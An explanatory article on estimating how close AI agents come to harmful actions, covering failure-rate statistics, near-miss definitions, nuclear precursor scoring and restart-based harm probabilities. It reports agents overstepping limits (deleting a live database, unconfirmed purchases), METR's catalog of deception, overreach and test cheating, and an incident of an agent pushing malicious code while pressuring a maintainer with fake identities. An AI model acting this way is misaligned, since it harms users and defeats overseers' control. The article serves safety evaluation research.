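# Measuring how close an AI came to a harmful action

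## Why counting failures says little about rare ones

Measuring how close an AI came to a harmful action is a kind of safety testing for AI agents, which are AI systems that act as well as write. An ordinary safety test records whether the agent did something harmful. This method estimates how probable harm was from each point in an attempt, typically by restarting the agent there many times and counting how often harm follows. Suppose an agent has been told to leave a company's database alone. On one attempt, it never goes near the database. On another, it writes the command to delete the database and then cancels. An ordinary test counts both attempts as safe, but most people would want to know about the second.

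### Why the same task can end differently

An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code that ties them to the model "scaffolding". The model reads the user's request and writes an action, then the scaffolding carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes the next action, and this repeats until the task is done. A run, which many papers call a "trajectory", is everything an agent writes and does on one attempt at a task, together with the environment's responses.

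Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The model writes its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. If one token is 1,000 times as probable as the only alternative at temperature 1, it is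 about 19,000 times as probable at temperature 0.7.

Developers often also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings of two families of open models. Llama 3.1 runs at temperature 0.6 and keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Qwen2.5 runs at temperature 0.7, keeps 80%, and never considers more than 20 tokens. Under either cutoff, the rival in the example above would never be drawn, so a rare failure in such a model more often results from a series of choices that were each only moderately unlikely.

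A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. Changing the order changes the rounding errors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers matched. An agent's behavior can also vary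 because web pages change and tools time out, and each of its later actions builds on what came before.

### What the judge's label leaves out

To estimate how often runs fail, testers need a judge, which can be a program, a model or a person, to label each run 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is safe. A program might check whether the database still exists. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to look for violations of a list of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a run from the start ends in the harmful event.

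A measured failure rate depends partly on what the judge counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues score a malformed command as safe because it never reaches the environment and so cannot harm anything. That rule is sensible for measuring damage, but it gives the same score to an agent that mistypes a command to delete the database and an agent that never tried to delete it. The gap between attempted and completed violations can be large. In one stress condition in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Kaur (2026) concludes more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is a property of the model, the testing procedure and the judge together. A stricter judge that flags borderline outputs raises the rate even if the model stays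 the same.

Even a perfect judge returns one bit per run, though, and when failures are rare nearly every bit is a zero.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs and none of them is harmful. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually set the upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% confidence upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has long been used in medicine, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment lacks the side effect.

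After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. A rate of 1 in 50 is within that bound. An agent with that rate would complete 100 runs without a failure 13% of the time, and an agent that fails once in a million runs would do so 99.99% of the time. The same record is consistent with both agents, although one fails 20,000 times as often.

More runs help, but slowly. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that zero failures on them puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the failure rate. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that an agent with a given true failure rate shows no failures in testing.

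| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The top row shows that an agent that fails once in a hundred runs will almost never get through 520 without a failure, so a clean record is strong evidence against harms that common. Kaur uses this point against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. Further down, the result hardly depends on the failure rate. Agents that fail once in 10,000 runs and once in 100,000 runs both pass the 520 runs about 95% of the time or more, so a pass gives a tester almost no evidence about which of the two rates an agent has. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point about far lower rates in *Estimating the Probabilities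 of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. When the true rate is far below 1/n, the rate measured over n runs is almost always 0, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The table also assumes that the runs are independent, so it overstates how much information most benchmarks provide. Their prompts tend to come in families of paraphrases, and a model that handles one paraphrase well will probably handle the others well too. Under the standard correction that Kaur applies, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

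Researchers ran into this problem well before language models became agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even a test as long as its training would have had about a one-in-fifteen chance of showing no falls. In direct tests of 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell. Counting falls could not rank those 36, though some were several times more reliable than others.

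### The error of direct sampling

Seeing a failure or two does not settle the matter either. Direct sampling estimates p by the share of runs that were harmful. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives its relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative error depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. If p = 0.0001 and n = 4,000, np is 0.4 and the relative error is about 158%. A suite of 4,000 tests would be almost twice the size of the largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed.

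Suppose an AI fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, and a tester runs it 4,000 times. About 67% of the time, the tester sees no failures and estimates the rate as zero. About 27% of the time, there is exactly one failure, and the estimate is 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times too high. The other 6% of the time, there are two or more failures, and the estimate is at least five times too high. No possible estimate is within a factor of two of the true rate. To reduce the relative error to 10%, the tester needs roughly 100/p runs, where p is the true failure rate, or a million runs in this case. Uesato and colleagues found that direct sampling for their humanoid took about 510,000 episodes before its estimate fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. That many episodes can be run in a simulator, but mostly not with an agent that spends an hour on each task.

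### Small rates at large scale

Failure rates too small to measure can still matter, because a popular system makes many runs. At one failure per million runs, a billion runs would produce about 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable if each failure is a rude email, but not if each is a deleted database. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 test runs can only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is consistent with anything from zero to three million failures in a billion runs.

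Older industries set targets in this range. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through flying alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score for agents, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would look fine on average.

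A record of failed attempts is also less reassuring when an agent can try the same dangerous task repeatedly, especially if it keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent just before each milestone ten times, and it fails all forty times. Suppose that in deployment the agent has a small chance q of passing each milestone and makes B attempts at milestones in all. Its chance of completing the task is about Bq⁴ if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and about (Bq)⁴/24 if it keeps each milestone it has passed. The second grows far faster with B. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test record supports, at 97.5% confidence, a completion probability of at most 1% for at least 169 attempts. If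 the agent keeps all its progress, the record supports that limit for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the test, which the test cannot check.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can arise in two ways. An agent may fail every time on one rare kind of input, which makes up one task in a thousand, and never on the others. Or it may produce a rare bad output, failing one time in a thousand on every ordinary task. A test that runs each task once should find about the same number of failures either way.

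Uesato and colleagues' notation distinguishes rare inputs from rare outputs. The outcome of a run depends on x, the starting conditions, which the tester can choose, and on Z, all later randomness in the agent and the environment, which the tester cannot control. Each x has its own failure probability f(x), and the overall failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the starting conditions that occur. With rare inputs, f(x) is 1 for a few starting conditions and 0 for the rest, whereas with rare outputs it is a small number, such as 0.001, for all of them.

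Wu and Hilton study failures that depend only on rare inputs. They run small models at temperature 0 and treat them as deterministic, so the only randomness is in how the prompt is generated. These failures are worrying because an attacker who finds the right prompt can cause them repeatedly. Lin and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and search over the runs that could follow from it. They find harmful runs on prompts where a single run at temperature 0 was safe.

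Published figures do not always show whether a failure came from a bad prompt or an unlucky sample. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four the card noted trouble in about half of the samples, so that failure came more from the prompt than from an unlucky sample. Readers cannot tell which explanation fits the other three, and nobody can work out the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

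The distinction also limits what measuring closeness can do. Restarting an agent partway through an ordinary run can reveal rare outputs, because the agent gets many chances to continue differently from the same point, but it will not reveal a failure that depends on a request nobody made during the test. For the failures it can reveal, it is still unclear how a tester can measure a run's closeness to harm when the harm may be too rare to observe, and whether near misses in testing predict harm in deployment better than a count of failures does.

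## What it can mean to come close to a harmful action

An agent that writes a command to delete a database and then cancels it seems to have come close to doing harm. Someone who says so may mean that the agent was likely to send the command, or only that it was one keystroke away from sending it. The table sets out five notions of closeness, all for runs that ended safely, and applies each to this example. A state is a point within a run, consisting of the text and actions so far and the condition of the environment, such as which files exist.

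| Notion | Definition | The cancelled deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability, h(s) | The probability that a run now in state s ends in the harmful event, if the same agent continues in the same environment | In 30 of 100 restarts from the finished but unsent command, the agent sends it, so h(s) is about 0.3 |
| Progress | The number of steps towards the harmful event that the agent has completed, or the number that remain | One step remains |
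| Severity | A graded score for what the agent actually did, compared with the score at which the judge calls a run harmful | 4 out of 10, where the judge calls runs harmful from 7 upwards |
| Latent failure | The agent skipped a required check and reached an acceptable result by luck | Applies if the agent never checked whether the database was live and cancelled for an unrelated reason |
| Smallest change | The smallest change in circumstances that would have brought harm | A slightly different random draw when the agent chose to cancel |

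A run is a near miss at level c if it ended safely but passed through a state with a harm probability of at least c. If the highest harm probability in the run above was 0.3, the run is a near miss at level 0.1 but not at level 0.5.

### Scoring nuclear events by probability

Nuclear regulators have scored near misses by probability for more than four decades. In 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which published its first major report in 1982. An NRC staff paper (1999) describes the program as studying sequences of events that could have caused severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred".

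The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two scores. The conditional core damage probability applies when an event that could start an accident has occurred, such as an unexpected reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power. It is the probability that core damage follows, given that event and any equipment that was already out of order. The increase in core damage probability applies when equipment was out of order but no such event occurred. It measures how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a reactor shut down while equipment was faulty, analysts calculate both scores and keep the higher.

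An event that scores at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, is generally a precursor. At 10⁻⁴ it is an "important" precursor, and at 10⁻³ a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. For shutdowns and similar events, the NRC raises the lowest threshold at some plants so that routine shutdowns do not count. Most reports from plants never get a detailed score. Of the 165 event reports plants filed in 2024, the NRC screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24 as potential precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

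To score an event in detail, analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which contains the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage and the probability of each. They adjust the model to match what failed in the event, calculate the probability of core damage given those failures, and allow for repairs the crew could have made. A 1985 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio scored 10⁻², or 1 in 100. The plant lost the main water supply to its steam generators, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The crew recovered from all three. The NRC's list of significant precursors excludes the Three Mile Island accident because core damage occurred there.

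The first of the two scores is effectively a harm probability, but the NRC cannot measure it by experiment because nobody can return Davis-Besse to the moment the valve stuck and run the event 100 more times. The figure of 1 in 100 comes from a model, so any mistake in the model affects the figure. By contrast, testers can often restart an AI agent in a simulated environment as many times as their resources allow.

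### Progress and severity

Counting the steps a model completes is easier than estimating a probability, and capability tests often report the count. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. No model before Mythos Preview had finished the attack, so counting only completed attacks would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first step.

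The number of steps an attempt completes does not measure how likely it was to succeed. The three completed attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, or more than half of the attack. If step 19 is beyond the model's ability, an attempt that reaches step 18 has no chance of succeeding. The fraction completed also depends on how testers divide the task. If they split the easy opening into twice as many steps, every failed attempt appears to get further. The counts also measure ability, because AISI had told its agents to attack. Without such instructions, an agent able to finish the attack might have no tendency to begin it.

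Severity is how bad the agent's conduct was. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, catalogs 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much human oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. METR also highlights the cases whose severity approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an AI runs outside human control.

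A case just below that threshold was not necessarily about to cross it. An agent might lie every day about a small shortcut and never do anything worse. We also can't use the catalog to estimate how often agents go further, because its cases were selected. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the 18 that looked most interesting in a quick review. Most of the other cases come from what companies chose to publish.

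### Latent failures

An agent can reach the right result without taking the steps that would make it reliable. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in simulated airline customer service. In one scenario, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking date. Some agents took the customer's word and canceled. The customer was telling the truth, so the run passed the usual test, which compares the final database with the correct one.

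To find these runs, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, an earlier system in which a language model turns a company's written policies into short programs. Each program checks calls to one tool that changes data. The one for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking date and compares it with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs these programs while the agent works and blocks actions that break the rules, but the researchers ran them on finished runs instead. Wherever an agent had changed data, they noted which facts the matching program looked up, then checked whether the agent had already made the same lookup or another that would have supplied the same fact. If it hadn't, the agent had acted without the information the policy required.

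They tested six models on 50 tasks, with four runs per task, or 200 runs per model. Between 85 and 144 of each model's runs included a tool call that changed data. Of those, 8% to 17% were latent failures, which is 4% to 8.5% of all 200 runs. The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before they moved a customer onto it.

These rates depend heavily on the search method. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand and found latent failures in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, and the main results rely on it. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every latent failure, but it wrongly flagged so many other runs that the measured rate rose to 17% for one agent and 20% for the other.

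The researchers found no clear relationship between how often agents skip checks and how often they break rules. GPT-5-chat had open policy violations in 12% of its runs, the lowest rate of the six models, but it had latent failures in 17% of the runs that changed data, the highest rate. Six models on one benchmark are too little evidence to conclude that the two are unrelated, but a low violation rate clearly doesn't guarantee careful checking.

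Rabinovich and colleagues also call these runs near misses, yet the harm probability in such a run may be zero. If a tester restarts the agent just before the cancellation, the booking date is unchanged, so canceling is still within the rules. The danger is that other customers may lie or misremember, and restarting cannot reveal such rare inputs.

The NRC includes latent faults in the score. In one of its examples, a reactor shuts down smoothly without needing a certain backup pump. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. Analysts who have not yet finished scoring the shutdown can then count the pump as failed. A tester could score the airline agent similarly. If 1 in 50 customers who asked to cancel falsely claimed to have booked that day, each unchecked cancellation would have about a 2% chance of breaking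 the policy.

### The smallest change that would have brought harm

That calculation replaces one honest customer with a whole population. Another approach is to keep the run as it was and ask how little would have had to change for it to end in harm. Psychologists have studied this idea through the word "almost". Kahneman and Varey argue in *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (2008, first published in 1990) that a statement such as "X almost happened" is about the history of this world and does not invoke an alternative one.

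*Understanding "almost"* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes two probabilities that Kahneman and Varey distinguish. A disposition is the probability of an outcome before the episode starts, such as how often a soccer player misses penalties. A propensity is the probability of that outcome as the episode unfolds, so it rises when the ball heads for the post. In an agent's run, the failure rate p corresponds to the disposition and h(s) to the propensity.

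Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum showed 40 people drawings of a ball landing short of a target and asked whether it had "almost reached" it. The extra force the throw would have needed predicted the answers better than the remaining distance, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.82. People were less likely to say "almost" when a wall stood in the way, even if the ball had stopped at the same spot. In a later experiment with darts, people were more likely to say "almost hit" when the thrower had done badly in practice. So surprise is part of what people mean by "almost". If they judge AI agents in the same way, a lapse by a usually safe agent will look like a closer call than the same lapse by an unsafe one, even if the unsafe agent was more likely to go on to cause harm.

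Some philosophers define risk partly by how easily an event could happen. On the standard account, the risk of an event depends on its probability. Pritchard, in *Risk* (2015), argues that this misses a certain kind of risk and proposes a modal account, on which the risk is high if little about the actual world would have to change for the event to happen. His main example, which Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) discuss at length in *Varieties of Risk*, compares two bombs. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by a huge margin, a minor soccer team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen of England speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of fourteen million to one for both bombs, but judges the lottery bomb far riskier because only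 a few balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

Ebert and colleagues presented the two cases to 105 people. Participants tended to prefer the second bomb, as Pritchard would expect, but most rated the two risks as equal. The preference may come from doubts about the stipulated odds. Ebert and colleagues used a bookmaker's quote to estimate that the real odds of the three events are nearer to 1 in 125 billion, so anyone with such doubts has a good probabilistic reason to choose the second bomb.

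Their main objection is that the modal account is of little use for making decisions. Nothing is more similar to the actual world than the actual world, so on this account anything true has the highest possible risk of being true. Suppose someone is about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If the asbestos is there, the modal risk is at its maximum, and if not, it is lower. To call the risk low, the person must already assume that the wall has no asbestos, which they do not know. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts and defends the claim that all truths are maximally risky, arguing that someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. Grossi thinks the claim seems absurd because people slip into thinking about probability, or about what the evidence supports instead of how things are. Grossi would keep the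 modal notion of risk alongside the probabilistic one.

The asbestos objection matters less when a tester looks back on a safe run, because the tester already knows that no harm occurred, but it matters again when the tester wants to predict the next run. Language models also raise a separate problem for the modal account, because the software draws their tokens at random, like balls in a lottery. If a different draw counts as a small change, any harmful action with a probability above zero could easily have happened. Grossi notes that in a lottery where the winner is tortured, the modal risk to each player stays the same however many tickets there are. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes the database in one run out of ten is no closer to doing so than an agent that deletes it in one run out of a billion.

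The accounts also differ on how risks combine. Ebert and colleagues point out that on the modal account, if every way something could happen is low risk, then the thing itself is low risk. The same is true of an account they propose, on which an event is risky if it would be normal, meaning it would need no special explanation. They count this in favor of both accounts because courts and regulators often reason this way. But it would be a dangerous rule for testing agents. If an agent has 100 independent ways to leak a file, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance of a leak is almost 10%.

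### Hard cases

Suppose that whenever an agent handles a certain complaint, it drafts a threatening email to the customer and always deletes it. If the harmful event is sending the email, the harm probability is zero throughout, even though the agent is one step from sending it each time it finishes the draft. The probability is the better guide to what the agent will do in the current system, but the step count matters more to a developer who is about to add a feature that sends drafts automatically. It is also hard to be sure that the agent always deletes the draft, since even 100 restarts that all end in deletion are consistent with a harm probability of up to about 3%. If the judge instead counts writing the threat as the harmful event, every one of these runs is a failure.

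A second agent sends the command to delete a live database, and only a software error prevents the deletion. The harm probability depends on the kind of error. If the server randomly drops 1 request in 50, the harm probability was 98% when the agent sent the command, so the run was a near miss by almost any threshold. If a bug in the test environment blocks every deletion, no restart can end in harm, so the harm probability is zero. That figure is correct for the environment as it stands, but it doesn't help anyone who plans to fix the bug. The smallest change that would have caused harm is a better guide for them, since it may be one line of code. Testers can also fix the bug before they restart the agent, or count sending the command as the harmful event.

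An agent that maintains a company's servers may be one command away from disaster all day. Suppose it would give that command in one out of a million continuations. Its progress toward disaster is the same at every moment, so measuring progress cannot identify the dangerous moments. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine uses a similar case to defend the modal account. Alex Honnold climbed the sheer face of El Capitan without a rope. His skill made a fall unlikely, but one misplaced foot would have killed him, so the essay concludes that he took a big risk. A defender of probability can agree, because even a small chance of death is serious. Similarly, the NRC generally records a one-in-a-million chance of core damage as a precursor. But Honnold's low probability of falling also depended on conditions that could change, such as the weather. A new version of the model or an unusual request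 might likewise make the server agent more likely to give the command, and a million restarts under today's conditions would not show this.

The hardest case happened in July 2026, when AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had open internet access and some of their developers' safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended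 on human vigilance. It also says it does not know how likely such behavior is in other conditions, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

Whether that run was a near miss depends on if the judge looks at actions or outcomes. If the harmful event is submitting malicious code to a real project, the agent did it, and the run was a failure. If the harmful event is the code reaching the project's users, the run ended safely, and its harm probability depends on how likely the maintainer was to give in. Testers cannot measure that by restarting the run, because the maintainer is a real person who now knows about the attack, and repeating it on others would be wrong. They could use a simulated maintainer, but the estimate would only be as accurate as the simulation.

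When an outcome can only come about through the agent's action, its probability is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability that the outcome follows. The probability of the action mostly reflects the agent, while the probability that the outcome follows mostly reflects the people and safeguards around the agent. A tester who looks only at outcomes therefore gives the agent credit for harm that other people or safeguards prevented. But the tester can't tell from actions alone whether the agent's targets were well protected.

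### Checking closeness against frequencies

The main advantage of harm probability is that testers can check their estimates of it. Suppose they estimate a harm probability of 0.2 for each of 50 states from different runs. If they restart the agent once from each state, about 10 of the continuations should end in harm. If 30 do, the estimates were far too low. No similar test could refute the claim that an agent was one step from harm or scored 4 out of 10 for severity, because neither implies anything about how often harm follows. Testers can establish that an agent skipped a check, or that a particular change would have led to harm. But to call one change smaller than another, they need a way to compare changes as different as a customer lying and a bug being repaired, and restarting the agent doesn't provide one.

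Step counts and severity scores may still help predict harm. To check, testers would have to restart the AI repeatedly from states with different scores and see whether harm follows more often from those with higher scores. This is practical only if they can restore the environment and if harm is common enough to appear in the number of restarts they can run.

Harm probability doesn't include how bad the harm would be, so the probability at which a near miss deserves attention has to depend on the severity of the harm. A low harm probability also doesn't show whether the agent held back on its own or something else stopped it. The measurement holds only for the environment in which testers made it. If all the simulated customers are honest, the airline agent that believes whatever customers tell it will look perfectly safe.

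## The probability of harm from a given point in a run

The harm probability of a state, h(s), covers everything that could still happen in the run, so it can be high even when the next action is certain to be safe. After the run ends, h equals the judge's label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe.

All earlier values follow from those final ones. If the run could move from s to any of several states s′, then

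h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum covers every possible next state. In words, the harm probability at a state is the average of the harm probabilities one step later, weighted by how likely each next state is. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give this equation for a language model that adds one token per step. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call the same quantity the "prefix value function", a prefix being the text written so far. For an agent, a step can also be a whole action together with the environment's response, in which case P covers the randomness in both.

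### A worked example

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old records from a test copy of its database. In 10% of runs, the agent connects to the live database by mistake. In 20% of those runs, it writes a command to delete the live data, and in the rest it reads a few records and disconnects. When the agent writes the command, it has a 50% chance of sending it and otherwise cancels it.

The harm probabilities come from working backwards. With the command written but not sent, h is 0.5. Just after the agent connects to the live database, h is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. At the start, h is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01.

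| Course of the run | Share of runs | h at the start | h after step 1 | h after step 2 | h at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the test copy | 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connects to the live database, only reads | 8% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes the command, cancels it | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Writes the command, sends it | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average over all runs | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

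The value at the start is the failure rate, p. The bottom row shows that the average over all runs stays at p at every later step, even though the values for individual runs rise and fall. The average cannot change because each value is the average of the values that can follow it.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, illustrates this with markets where people trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The price of such a contract can be read as the event's probability in percent. In 30 baseball games where the price of a home win started near 50, the prices halfway through ranged from 7 to 93 and averaged 49.6.

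Testers can check their estimates by comparing the average estimated probability of harm at different points in the same runs. If the average across a fair sample of runs is 1% early on and 5% later, and the gap is too large to be chance, some of the estimates are wrong.

A real model has too many possible continuations for anyone to calculate h exactly by working backwards. Yang and colleagues note that even GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can write about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Calculating h everywhere would also include finding the failure rate, which is the original problem, because the failure rate is h at the start. Testers have to estimate h instead.

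### What extra continuations add

Suppose a tester takes N independent runs to a fixed step, samples k continuations from each, and estimates p by the share of all Nk continuations that end in harm. The estimate is right on average for any k. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

(1/N) × [Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)]/k]

where Var(h) is the variance of h across runs at that step and E means the average over runs. The first term reflects luck in which states the N runs reached. The second reflects luck in what happened afterwards. A single continuation from a state with harm probability h has variance h(1 − h), and averaging k of them divides that by k. When k is 1, the terms in the brackets add up to p(1 − p), the variance of an ordinary run's outcome.

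In the database example, p(1 − p) is 0.0099. After step 1, 10% of runs have h = 0.1 and the rest have h = 0, so Var(h) is 0.0009 and E[h(1 − h)] is 0.009. Using ten continuations per run reduces the variance per run from 0.0099 to 0.0018, which lowers the relative error of the estimate over 1,000 runs from 31% to 13%.

Continuations are less useful if they start after step 2. By then, 2% of runs have h = 0.5 and the rest have h = 0. Var(h) is now 0.0049, so ten continuations only reduce the variance per run to 0.0054, and the relative error over 1,000 runs is 23%. Much of the variance comes from which runs got as far as writing the command, and adding continuations cannot reduce that part. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which studies how to train models to use tools, similarly concludes that when several actions are sampled from one state and several continuations after each action, more continuations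 per action cannot replace more actions.

Based on the same figures, about half of the uncertainty about whether a run ends in harm remains until the last step, the choice between sending and canceling. That choice contributes 0.005 to the total variance of 0.0099, while step 1 contributes 0.0009 and step 2 contributes 0.004.

The extra continuations also take compute. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same variance formula for a test in which a coding agent works on N rewritten versions of a program, K times each. Each attempt is a full run, and for a fixed total number of runs, K = 1 gives the lowest variance. Taking several continuations from a shared state can give lower variance for the same compute only because the tester runs the beginning once.

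Suppose that step 1 of the database task ends halfway through a run. Ten continuations and their shared first half then cost as much as 5.5 full runs. The variance is also 5.5 times lower, so the tester would have done equally well with 5.5 times as many ordinary runs. Three continuations would be better, since they cost as much as two full runs and reduce the variance by a factor of 2.5. If step 1 ended nine-tenths of the way through, ten continuations would cost only as much as 1.9 full runs. In general, if the shared beginning costs a and each continuation costs b, the best number of continuations is about

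k = √((a/b) × E[h(1 − h)]/Var(h))

Savings in practice can be modest. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train small models on branched runs, with up to three branching points per run and two continuations from each. Compared with seven independent runs, sharing the beginnings saved about 19% of the generated tokens in a simulated household and 31% in a simulated online shop. The formula also assumes that every run gets the same number of continuations. In the database example, this means 90% of continuations start from states where harm is impossible. Splitting methods save compute by concentrating on the partial runs that look most dangerous.

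### How common near misses can be

Testers could learn about rare harm from a moderate number of runs if near misses are far more common than failures, but there is a limit to how common near misses can be.

Suppose that a fraction q of runs reach a harm probability of at least c at some point. Pause each of these runs the first time it does so. From there, on average, at least a fraction c of them will end in harm, so at least cq of all runs end in harm. But only a fraction p of all runs do. Therefore

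q ≤ p/c

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Every harmful run counts towards q, because its harm probability is 1 at the end. The near misses are the rest, so they make up at most p/c − p of all runs. Dividing by p gives the maximum number of near misses per failure:

1/c − 1

Near misses can be at most nine times as common as failures at level 0.1, and at most equally common at level 0.5. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, prove an equivalent bound on how often a probability reaches a given level when the event never happens.

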